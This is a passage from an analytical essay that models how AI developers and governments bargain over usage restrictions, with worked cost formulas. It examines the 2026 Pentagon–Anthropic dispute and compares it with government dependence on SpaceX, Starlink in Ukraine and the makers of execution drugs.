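| 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what happens when any group is free to make its own deal, and the Shapley value as a standard of fairness under which parties that contribute more get more. This is why the two give different results when there are two identical developers. The ministry can replace either developer with the other, so neither has any bargaining power and the core gives them nothing. But the ministry needs at least one of them, so the Shapley value gives each a share.

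Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asymptotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, think the Shapley value is also the better prediction. In the core, a million sellers facing a million and one buyers would each get the full value of the good, but adding two sellers would cut the price to zero. They call this "preposterous". The Shapley value changes gradually as sellers are added.

Serrano describes a bargaining process that also produces the Shapley value, in which a party whose offer is rejected may have to leave for good. AI contracts carry some of this risk. When talks with Anthropic failed in February 2026, the US government banned the company's products, which reduced its own choice of suppliers. The core is probably the better guide when several developers are eager to sell and the government can make them bid against each other. When only a few are willing and any of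 them might drop out, the government should expect to give up more than the core implies.

Both results change if no developer can do the whole job. In the last section, developers A, B and C had spare capacities of 120, 80 and 60. Suppose the ministry needs 130 and a partial job is worthless to it. It then needs two developers, and any two are enough. The Shapley value gives each developer 1/6, twice what it would get if each could do the job alone, and the ministry's share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. C gets as much as A despite having half the capacity. Serrano gives a political example of the same effect. In a parliament of 100 seats, a party with 5 seats has as much power as each of two parties with 46, because any two of the three can form a majority.

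The developers still get nothing in the core here, because the ministry can drop any one of them. A developer can get something only if it is pivotal by itself, meaning its residual supply index is below 1.

### When one model is better than the rest

Real models differ in quality. Suppose A's model is worth 100 to the ministry and B's is worth 80, and that B would rather sell at a very low price than not sell at all. The ministry can get almost 80 without A, so it won't pay A more than 20. In the core, A gets somewhere between 0 and 20. Binmore and colleagues' rule gives A the full 20, and the formula from Nash's solution gives it 10. (The Shapley value gives A about 23, because it includes orders in which A reaches the ministry before B does. If B really is available, the ministry has no reason to pay that much.)

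| Other developers willing to sell | Most that A can secure |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One, with a model worth 80 | 20 |
| Five, each with a model worth 80 | 20 |
| One, with a model worth 95 | 5 |

Adding four developers with models like B's does not change A's limit, but adding one with a slightly better model cuts it by three quarters. An analyst estimating A's bargaining power should therefore look at the capability margin before counting firms.

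A developer's bargaining power depends on how much more its model is worth to the government than the next best one, which can be very different from its lead in benchmark points. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on the Intelligence Index. If the ministry only wants to match names across databases, both models may be worth 100 to it, and Anthropic could not secure any concessions. But if the use requires a capability level between the two models' scores, Astra is worth nothing for it, and Fable's three-point lead is worth the full 100.

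### Asking for a restriction instead of a price

A developer that wants to prevent a use will ask for a restriction rather than more money. Suppose the restriction costs the government c a month, mostly the value of the use it gives up, and that the contract binds both sides for H months. Accepting the restriction then costs cH in total. If the government switches to the next-best willing supplier, it loses m a month for the lag of L months, plus one-off costs S. Both totals are losses compared with using the refusing developer's model without limits, and L should be no longer than the contract. Accepting beats switching when:

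cH < mL + S

Suppose a restriction costs the government $1 million a month (c) over a 24-month contract (H). Switching suppliers would cost it $4 million a month (m) until the new supplier catches up, with no one-off costs (S = 0). Accepting the restriction then costs $24 million and switching costs $4 million times the lag in months (L), so the break-even lag is six months. The government will reject the restriction if a willing supplier can catch up in four months, and accept it if catching up takes eight. The agency that lost access to Fable 5.2 in an earlier example faced a lag of about four to eight months, so an analyst couldn't predict its choice from these costs.

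In general, the break-even lag is:

L = (cH − S) / m

If moving to a new supplier also costs $8 million in retraining and integration, the break-even lag falls from six months to four. If there are no one-off costs but the contract lasts one year instead of two, it falls to three months. The same condition implies that the costliest restriction a developer can get costs the government (mL + S) / H a month. A developer with a three-month lead could get a restriction that costs up to $0.5 million a month for two years. A developer with a short lead should ask for a narrower restriction or a shorter contract.

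The condition assumes that the government uses one developer for everything, perhaps because the restricted task runs on the same system as the rest of its work. If the government can buy B's model for the restricted use alone, the only drawbacks of A's restriction are the expense and lower quality of using B for that task. If B can already do the task almost as well, c is close to zero and the government will readily accept A's restriction. A then gets the contract, but the government still uses B's model to surveil residents.

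When the government can split the work between developers, even a binding contract with A delays the restricted use only until another willing developer can do it. The government's agreement to a restriction is therefore weak evidence that the restriction constrains it.

### Contracts the government can end at will

US government contracts rarely bind the government for the full term. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Services) (Short Form)* (1984), an official can end a contract "when it is in the Government's interest" and pay only for services already provided. Ending a contract this way isn't a breach, so contractors generally can't recover the profits they expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*.

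A government that can leave at any time can decide month by month, rather than comparing two years of restriction with the total loss from switching. Each month it compares what it loses by staying, c, with what it would lose by using the willing but weaker supplier, m. With S = 0, it stays only while c is less than m. Once the willing supplier has caught up, m is zero and the government leaves, so the restriction lasts at most L months.

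The table uses the same numbers as before (c = 1, m = 4 and S = 0).

| Lag (L) | Months the restriction lasts, binding two-year contract | Months it lasts, contract the government can end at will |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 (the government switches at once) | 3 |
| 5 months | 0 (the government switches at once) | 5 |
| 9 months | 24 | 9 |
| 12 months | 24 | 12 |

A government that has the right to leave a contract risks less by agreeing to a restriction, so it is more willing to accept one. This helps a developer with a short lead, which would otherwise get no restriction. But it hurts a developer with a long lead, because its restriction would have lasted much longer under a binding contract.

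L is an upper limit because rivals usually narrow the gap before they close it. If m falls steadily from 4 to 0 over eight months, it drops below c after six, and the government leaves then.

One-off switching costs can keep the government in the contract after the developer has lost its lead. Suppose the switching cost S is 10, the restriction costs the government 1 a month, and a rival catches up after nine months. If the government needs the model for 24 months in all, staying would cost another 15, so it pays the 10 and leaves. If it needs the model for only 18 months, staying would cost another 9, so it stays and accepts the restriction.

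Governments therefore gain bargaining power by making their systems easier to move to another model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a framework for model replaceability, so that a state can change models without losing control of the system around them. Public-sector guidance already recommends contracts that include the right to return to an earlier version and require tests before a new one goes into use, but the paper argues that such terms don't solve the problem by themselves. Hegseth's January order to build systems from replaceable parts has the same effect on S.

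A developer could ask for a minimum term or a payment on early termination, and the government would count the payment in S. Such terms are more realistic for AI than for most services, because many AI deals may fall outside the standard procurement rules. Tillipman describes Anthropic's July 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of that kind. But a government that expects a rival to catch up soon has little reason to agree to a long minimum term.

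### What the developer stands to lose

The developer has its own choice to make, between holding out and dropping the restriction. It does better by holding out when:

cost of conceding > lost profit on government work + other damage from the dispute

Suppose a government contract would earn a developer 40 in profit, and a public fight would cost it 15 in other sales. Refusing the government's demand would then cost the developer 55 in total. Conceding would cost it 70 because some staff and customers would leave, so it refuses. If the government were its main customer and the contract earned 400, refusing would cost 415, so it would concede.

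For Anthropic, the lost government revenue is small. Its Pentagon award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most about $25 million a quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the award was worth about 0.15% of revenue. The actual loss is smaller than the lost revenue, because serving the Pentagon also costs money. If computing capacity is scarce, the developer can sell what the government would have used to other customers.

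The damage to its other business could be much larger. In court filings reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately. It also said it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department. These estimates are probably high, because Anthropic was trying to persuade a court that it was suffering serious harm. Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in its prospectus, without the figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

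The extent of this damage depends on how far the government can restrict the developer's sales to other customers. Anthropic told customers that the supply chain designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. If so, a contractor can keep using Claude for its other work, and Anthropic keeps that revenue. Hegseth's broader ban on any business with military contractors would have eliminated much of that revenue. A court ruling on this point changes the developer's outside option, even if the government never buys from it again.

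Revenue from unrelated customers doesn't enter Nash's formula if the developer earns it with or without a deal. It still helps in practice, because a company that gets nearly all its income elsewhere can wait longer and take more risk, and in Nash's model a more cautious bargainer tends to get a worse deal. But this revenue doesn't make the government need the developer any more, so the government may still switch to a rival if the developer refuses.

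What a company loses by conceding is harder to measure. *Pathways to AGI* interprets the 2026 rush of new Claude users after OpenAI's deal as a sign that Anthropic's mission may fit its market better than critics had assumed. Some of those customers might have left if Anthropic had signed instead. A developer that loses researchers over a contract may also lose part of the lead that gave it bargaining power. Neither loss appears until after a company concedes, so an outside analyst can only guess at them from protests and departures elsewhere.

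A company's legal form may also affect what it will give up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This gives directors room to turn down profitable work, but they could also weigh those interests and accept it.

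Anthropic had already made concessions. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that the constitution (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. The company's usage policy for military work was also looser than its ordinary one, apart from the two prohibitions. This resembles an example in Nash's 1950 paper, in which two people with no money swap possessions, each giving up things that the other values more. A developer can give up limits it cares little about to keep the few it cares about most. The trade fails if the government also cares most about those few.

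### Where the assumptions fail

Nash assumes that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. Real negotiators have to guess, because the government knows more than the developer about how much it would lose by switching, and the developer knows more about how much conceding would hurt it. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Anthropic declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Two sides that misjudge each other can fail to agree even when some deal would have suited both, so a breakdown in talks doesn't prove that the developer lacked bargaining power.

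Public statements can also make agreement harder, because they make it more embarrassing to back down. After Anthropic's declaration, a concession would have damaged its reputation more. President Trump made backing down more embarrassing for the government too. He wrote of the company's technology that "We don't need it, we don't want it", and that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

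The model also treats the government as one decision-maker that bears all the losses from switching. In practice, the people who use an AI model every day bear most of the monthly loss m, while political leaders decide whether to accept the restriction. Tillipman notes that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. If leaders give little weight to their users' losses, the government may switch even when, by the formula, it should accept.

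Nash's 1950 model leaves out threats because it assumes that neither side can affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include them. If a government can threaten a developer, accepting the developer's terms has to cost the government less than both switching and the coercion cost K.

Some governments may reject any vendor limit on principle, whatever the forbidden use is worth to them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reads the Pentagon's position as an assertion of sovereign authority and says the same standard applied to Huawei and Kaspersky. The comparison is weak because Anthropic is a domestic company, while Huawei is Chinese and Kaspersky is Russian. But officials may well believe that a vendor should never decide what the military can do. They may also fear that accepting one developer's restriction will lead others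 to ask for the same.

An analyst can add this objection to the condition as a one-off cost of accepting, P:

cH + P < mL + S

In the two-year example, a P of 40 raises the break-even lag from six months to 16. If P is 72 or more, no lead is long enough to make accepting the better choice. Even if no replacement arrived during the contract, the government would lose 4 × 24 = 96 by switching and at least 24 + 72 = 96 by accepting.

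P probably depends on how the developer words the restriction. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a vendor would disable the model during an operation, and because they looked like an agreement rather than a constraint. A developer can lower P by wording its restriction this way, but if the government alone decides what the words mean, the restriction may no longer prevent the use.

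## Testing the method on the Pentagon and Anthropic

By September 2026 the US Department of Defense had moved most of its classified AI work from Claude to other companies' models, so an analyst can compare the method's answer with what happened. The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because anyone applying it now already knows how the dispute turned out.

### The position in February 2026

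Anthropic began the year as the incumbent. According to Amodei, it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its two-year agreement with the department, dating from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. Claude also reached classified users through the software company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Tillipman, citing the Washington Post, writes that Claude was generating proposed targets for the campaign in Iran.

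OpenAI, Google and xAI had also signed prototype agreements in 2025. Biddle reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to extend all four companies' agreements to its classified networks. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum had just ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, but Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A court later released emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the two men were arguing about these limits, not about the military's access to Claude.

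Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation shortly after the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

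### Three jobs with three different bars

The first step of the method is to name the use, and this dispute involved three: mass domestic surveillance, fully autonomous weapons, and everything the department was already doing with Claude.

Surveillance built on purchased records probably doesn't require a very capable model. OpenAI, Google and xAI very likely had models good enough for it in February. With Anthropic, that would make four companies.

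For autonomous weapons, the count may have been zero. Amodei argued that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets without a person involved. If so, Anthropic was withholding something no company could yet supply. The department could have settled for lower reliability, which would have raised the count. Amodei also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability and that the department had not accepted, so the restriction might not have been permanent.

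Anthropic had a strong position in the work Claude was already doing. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", so on the day of the break the other developers could supply none of the classified work, and Anthropic's residual supply index was zero. But its rivals already had contracts with the department and capable models. They lacked only installation on the right networks, which takes months rather than years.

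### Who accepted, and on what terms

xAI accepted the department's terms before Anthropic gave its final answer, so joint refusal had already failed. People familiar with the matter did not regard Grok as a full replacement for Claude, so a lot still depended on what OpenAI and Google decided.

| Developer | Accepted classified work | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | By late February 2026 | "All lawful purposes" |
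| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | "All lawful purposes", with three red lines and OpenAI's own safety software |
| Google | April 27 | Says its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision |

On May 1 the department announced agreements for its classified networks with all three and with several chip and cloud companies.

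The formula for joint refusal would not have predicted this reliably. An analyst who thought OpenAI and Google were each 80% likely to refuse would have estimated a 64% chance that both would refuse, but both accepted within two months. At 50% each, the chance falls to 25%. The formula's accuracy depends on estimates of each company's willingness to refuse, and in late February even press reports were wrong about which of the two was more likely to do so.

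OpenAI's deal, which Altman later called "rushed", was quick partly because the company had a head start. It had held a prototype contract since 2025. Biddle also describes a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, that indicates agreement to an expanded version of that contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the version released to Biddle was only a draft, but they were evidently working on an expansion three weeks before the break.

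The limits OpenAI kept look at least as broad as Anthropic's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists them as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI also says it won't supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones). The edge restriction keeps OpenAI's models out of some autonomous weapons whatever the contract says, because a drone that has lost its connection can't reach a model in the cloud. Such a drone could still run a small enough open-weight model.

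On paper, the department replaced a supplier that had two restrictions with one that had three. According to Scientific American, OpenAI ended up adding the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had advocated. Tillipman says the difference is that Anthropic reportedly wanted to enforce its limits itself, while OpenAI's depend on how the government reads the law. If Tillipman is right, the department was less concerned about losing the two uses than about letting a vendor decide what counted as one of them.

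### How long the switch took

Hegseth's six-month period ended on August 27. On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the whole migration would take seven months.

Maven moved sooner. Michael said only that its transition had happened "months ago", but other reports help to narrow the dates:

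- On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That puts the start in mid-April or later.
- On June 8 the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
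- If "months ago" means at least two months before September 10, Maven's move was complete by about July 10.

Maven's migration therefore ended between two and four and a half months after the break, and the June report makes the later part of that range more likely.

The department had a working model throughout. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, citing CBS News, reported that Claude remained in use in the Iran war after the ban. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying it at "nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. The refusal caused trouble and expense but apparently little or no delay to work Anthropic did not object to.

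The lag for the two restricted uses is harder to estimate, because L includes only the delay that the refusal added. Anthropic says its contracts had never covered either use, so the department would have had to build both from scratch even with Claude. L was zero if the department could start building on Grok or ChatGPT as soon as it could have started on Claude, and at most about seven months if it had to wait for a replacement to reach the right network. It isn't public whether the department had any such project ready to start. For autonomous weapons, if Amodei was right about reliability, L was zero because the department would have had to wait for more reliable models even if Anthropic hadn't refused.

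Installation accounts for much of the seven months, and it can be slow even for a vendor that has accepted the terms. In December 2025 officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. Vincent reports that the dispute derailed the plan for Claude. ChatGPT and Grok didn't arrive until August 31, almost nine months after the announcement. An analyst who had looked only at capability would have put L close to zero for most of Claude's work and missed nearly all of the migration time.

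Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any single supplier might fall behind the frontier. The department is responding by keeping several models installed, which also weakens any future refusal. If a developer refused in 2027, its competitors' models would already be running on the classified networks, with users who know them, so the lag and the one-off cost of switching would both be smaller than when Anthropic refused.

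The courts had little chance to affect the migration. An appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), days before the last of the work was due to move.

### Whether the replacements were worse

Michael said that the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If he is right, Anthropic's capability margin for this work would be negative.

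Michael led the negotiations that failed, so he is not a neutral witness. Users who tried a new version of ChatGPT may also have been comparing it with a version of Claude that was several months old, which would make the comparison uneven in a year when the best models changed every few weeks. Still, no public evidence contradicts the claim that the replacements were good enough for Maven, and the department completed the move during a military campaign.

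Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent gave more varied accounts, though they were discussing GenAI.mil rather than classified systems. One used the tools for everything possible and had told staff not to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

The official blamed the government's platform for the twelvefold difference, so the difference isn't strong evidence for Claude. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents, connect other software to the models or use AI inside an inbox, and Claude would presumably have been slow there too. The complaint is better evidence that the department was getting less from every model than it could have.

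These accounts suggest that the monthly loss m on Maven was near zero by September. They include very little evidence about the spring, when the replacements were less familiar and OpenAI's and xAI's models were older.

### The agencies that wanted Mythos

While part of the department was removing Claude, the department's electronic spying agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, to attack foreign networks or prepare to. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed that report on June 5. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency.

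Hegseth's six-month handover period had not ended, so some use of Anthropic's products in June was to be expected. But Mythos came out after the designation, so the NSA was starting to use a new product from a company that the department had told everyone to stop using.

Civilian agencies were also interested, but their technology leaders said the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, June 24, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

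The obvious explanation for the NSA's interest is Anthropic's lead in hacking. Several companies sold models that could summarize documents or support Maven, so the department could replace Anthropic in that work without losing much. Anthropic seemed to be further ahead in hacking, where a lead of a few months matters more. A large lead in this one area was apparently enough for officials to tolerate a supplier that their own department had blacklisted.

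That lead may have been brief. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, although the index compares public models and doesn't include Mythos.

The margin may also be only part of the explanation. OpenAI's amended agreement excludes the department's intelligence agencies, so the NSA might have had fewer suppliers than the rest of the department. That would have given it a reason to use Mythos even if OpenAI's model had been just as good.

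More importantly, Anthropic wasn't refusing this work. Its usage policy for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations, and Amodei listed cyber operations among the things Claude was doing for national security agencies. So the NSA's use shows how much the government wanted the model, but not that Anthropic could have stopped the agency from doing anything. In a real test, Anthropic would forbid a particular kind of hacking, and the NSA would either give it up or do it later with another company's model.

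In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a presumably very useful model because of a decision by the White House, not Anthropic. This limits the conclusion in the other direction. A large margin gives a government's own specialists a strong reason to keep a supplier, but they may not make the decision.

### Filling in the accept-or-switch condition

The last step is to estimate whether the department should have accepted Anthropic's restrictions or switched. Accepting is cheaper when:

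cH + P < mL + S

As before, accepting costs c a month for H months, plus a one-off P for the objection in principle to vendor limits. Switching costs m a month for L months, plus a one-off S. Very few of these values are in the public record.

| Variable | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| c | $0–2 million a month | Guess |
| H | 1–17 months | About 17 months of the 2025 agreement remained; the low end is a guess that the department could leave at will |
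| m | $0–8 million a month | Guess; the contract's ceiling averages about $8 million a month |
| L | 2–7 months | Estimated from the dates of the Maven and full migrations |
| S | $10–100 million | Guess |
| P | Unknown | Inferred below from the department's choice |

The low end of c reflects Amodei's statement that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the department may have been thinking of uses it hadn't started yet. S is at least substantial. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reports that Maven relied on multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Switching to other models meant rebuilding and retesting them.

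Taking roughly the middle of each range, with H at the full 17 months, gives:

- cost of accepting: 1 × 17 + P = $17 million + P
- cost of switching: 4 × 4.5 + 55 = $73 million

The department switched, so if these guesses were right and it was minimizing its costs, P was more than $56 million. Across the full ranges, the smallest P that would explain its choice runs from zero to $156 million. At the low end, the restrictions cost so much and switching so little that the department would have switched even with no objection in principle, while at the high end only a strong objection could explain the switch.

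Anthropic also made switching cheaper. On February 26, before the department had decided anything, Amodei promised to enable a smooth transition and keep the company's models available for as long as required. If the department believed this, it could expect to lose almost nothing while waiting for replacements, so the mL term drops out. In the middle case, this lowers the cost of switching from $73 million to $55 million and the P needed to explain the choice from $56 million to $38 million. A threat to cut off service at once would have raised m enormously during a war, but it might also have led to compulsion rather than acceptance. Tillipman cites a report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

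Even $56 million is a small sum for a department with a budget of close to a trillion dollars a year, or more than $100 million an hour. If its leaders disliked vendor limits even mildly, that dislike could outweigh everything else in the condition.

Two facts suggest that they disliked them more than mildly. First, the department could have kept Claude for the work Anthropic allowed and used Grok for the rest, since xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes". That would have cost far less than replacing Claude everywhere. Second, the department then signed with OpenAI, which forbids the same two uses on paper but lets the government interpret the law that defines them. Both choices make more sense if P was large than if c was. A longer lead might therefore not have changed the result for Anthropic.

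P probably varied within the government, however. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. The NSA's use of Mythos also suggests that officials differed. An analyst should therefore estimate P separately for the officials who will use the model and for those who can overrule them, and give most weight to the second group when the dispute is as public as this one.

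## What happened when governments depended on one supplier in other industries

The Pentagon had several capable developers to choose from and took about seven months to replace Claude. Governments have also quarreled with suppliers that were much harder to replace. The US government depends on SpaceX for rockets, Ukraine depends on SpaceX's satellites, and American prisons depended on a handful of drug makers.

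### SpaceX and the contracts that were too important to cut

On June 5, 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies. TRT World's *Musk says SpaceX will decommission Dragon spacecraft after rift with Trump* (2025) valued the contracts at risk at about $22 billion. Musk, until recently a senior adviser to Trump, replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft "immediately". He withdrew the threat about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*.

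Dragon was the only American spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. Without it, NASA would have depended on Russia, according to Fortune's *Musk’s threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025). Boeing's Starliner was supposed to be the second American option, but it was years late, and after its first crewed flight in 2024 NASA decided it was too unsafe to bring the crew home. The Washington Post's *NASA, Pentagon push for SpaceX alternatives amid Trump’s feud with Musk* reported that NASA hoped to fly Starliner again in early 2026, perhaps with only cargo, so a replacement for Dragon was at least half a year away and probably much further.

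The Pentagon had three suppliers for military satellite launches in 2025, but counting them would have greatly overstated how easily it could do without SpaceX. In April, it divided $13.5 billion of launch contracts among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, with $5.9 billion, or about 44%, going to SpaceX. Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* reported that SpaceX would get the vast majority of the first year's missions and could launch far more often than the other two. By June, Blue Origin's new rocket had flown once and United Launch Alliance's twice.

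The White House then checked whether it could carry out Trump's threat. It told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of their SpaceX contracts, a request that one person familiar with the order described as "for political ammunition" (KSL, *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*). On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked agencies for scorecards giving each contract's value and any viable competitors, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials concluded the Defense Department and NASA couldn't do without most of the contracts.

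Officials also looked for other suppliers. They asked at least three rocket companies when their vehicles would be ready. For Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, the administration courted Amazon's satellite business and large defense contractors, though Stone reported that the search for alternatives had begun before the quarrel.

Less than nine months later, the same administration excluded Anthropic, even though the company had promised to keep its models available until replacements were ready. SpaceX had kept most of its contracts after Musk threatened to cut off NASA's access to the space station, probably in large part because SpaceX was harder to replace. But Musk also backed down within hours, and SpaceX wasn't asking for a say in how the government used its rockets. The quarrel with Musk is good evidence that a sole supplier is hard to punish, but weaker evidence that SpaceX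 could have made the government accept a restriction.

### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX has restricted how its customers use Starlink, its satellite internet service. According to a Reuters investigation that ARISE News summarized, Elon Musk ordered staff to cut coverage around Kherson in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, drones lost their connections, and Ukrainian troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later retook. SpaceX disputes the report but hasn't said which part is wrong.

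Russian troops also used Starlink until February 5, 2026, when SpaceX cut off terminals that weren't registered in Ukraine. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that Russian units relied mainly on traditional communications for several days. By February 9, according to a Ukrainian adviser, Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. Russia apparently had a substitute ready, though a worse one.

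Ukraine had no such substitute in October 2026. On October 14, its drones began losing their satellite connection when they flew faster than 160 kilometers an hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limits hampered the drones that shoot down Russian drones and the drones that carry supplies to soldiers. Ukraine's defense ministry said on October 24 that the limits had been lifted, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026).

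It isn't clear who imposed the limits. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to slow Starshield, the military version of Starlink, came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request. Musk first said that the US government decides any limits on Starshield. On October 24 he said that Ukraine had broken the terms of the civilian service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that "That loophole was closed last week" (Hearn, 2026, *Starlink Lifts Restrictions on Ukraine, President Zelensky Says*). Ukrainian officials disputed that Ukraine had broken the terms, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

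Both explanations could be partly true, because Ukraine uses both services. If Musk is right, a company enforced a restriction on a government, but if the officials are right, one government used a company's product to pressure another. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

Even the restriction was unclear. Musk said the civilian service allowed "civilian or defensive use", but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes terms on Starlink's website under which the service isn't intended for offensive or defensive weaponry. Using it for a drone that shoots down other drones would be acceptable under Musk's wording but not under the website's.

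Ukraine's alternatives were expensive or years away. The table draws on Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*.

| Alternative | Status in late October 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| OneWeb (French and British) | Operating, with more than 600 satellites | Heavy terminals that cost up to $10,000 |
| OBRIA (Ukrainian and Danish) | One test satellite in orbit | May never reach Starlink's scale |
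| ICEYE and Nokia (Finnish) | First satellites expected in 2028 | Ukraine has only agreed to explore it |
| IRIS² (European Union) | First launches expected in 2029 | Years away, with a growing budget |

Ukraine and its allies are paying SpaceX for launches even though they want to depend on it less. The company launched OBRIA's test satellite and is due to launch the next 32 satellites for OneWeb.

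Ukraine could not switch suppliers quickly and had no legal power over SpaceX, so it appealed to American politicians and the public. After service returned, President Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump. But in November, Ukraine reported new speed limits on Starshield, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Later that month, Zelensky said service was normal over Ukrainian-held territory but still limited over occupied land, as Charter 97's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026) reported. By December 1, Ukraine was finding workarounds and other militaries were looking for alternatives, according to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026).

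### The drug makers that refused to supply executions

At the start of 2011, 35 US states and the federal government used lethal injection as their main method of execution, according to *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure*. Most gave three drugs in sequence, starting with the anesthetic sodium thiopental, which only one American company, Hospira, made.

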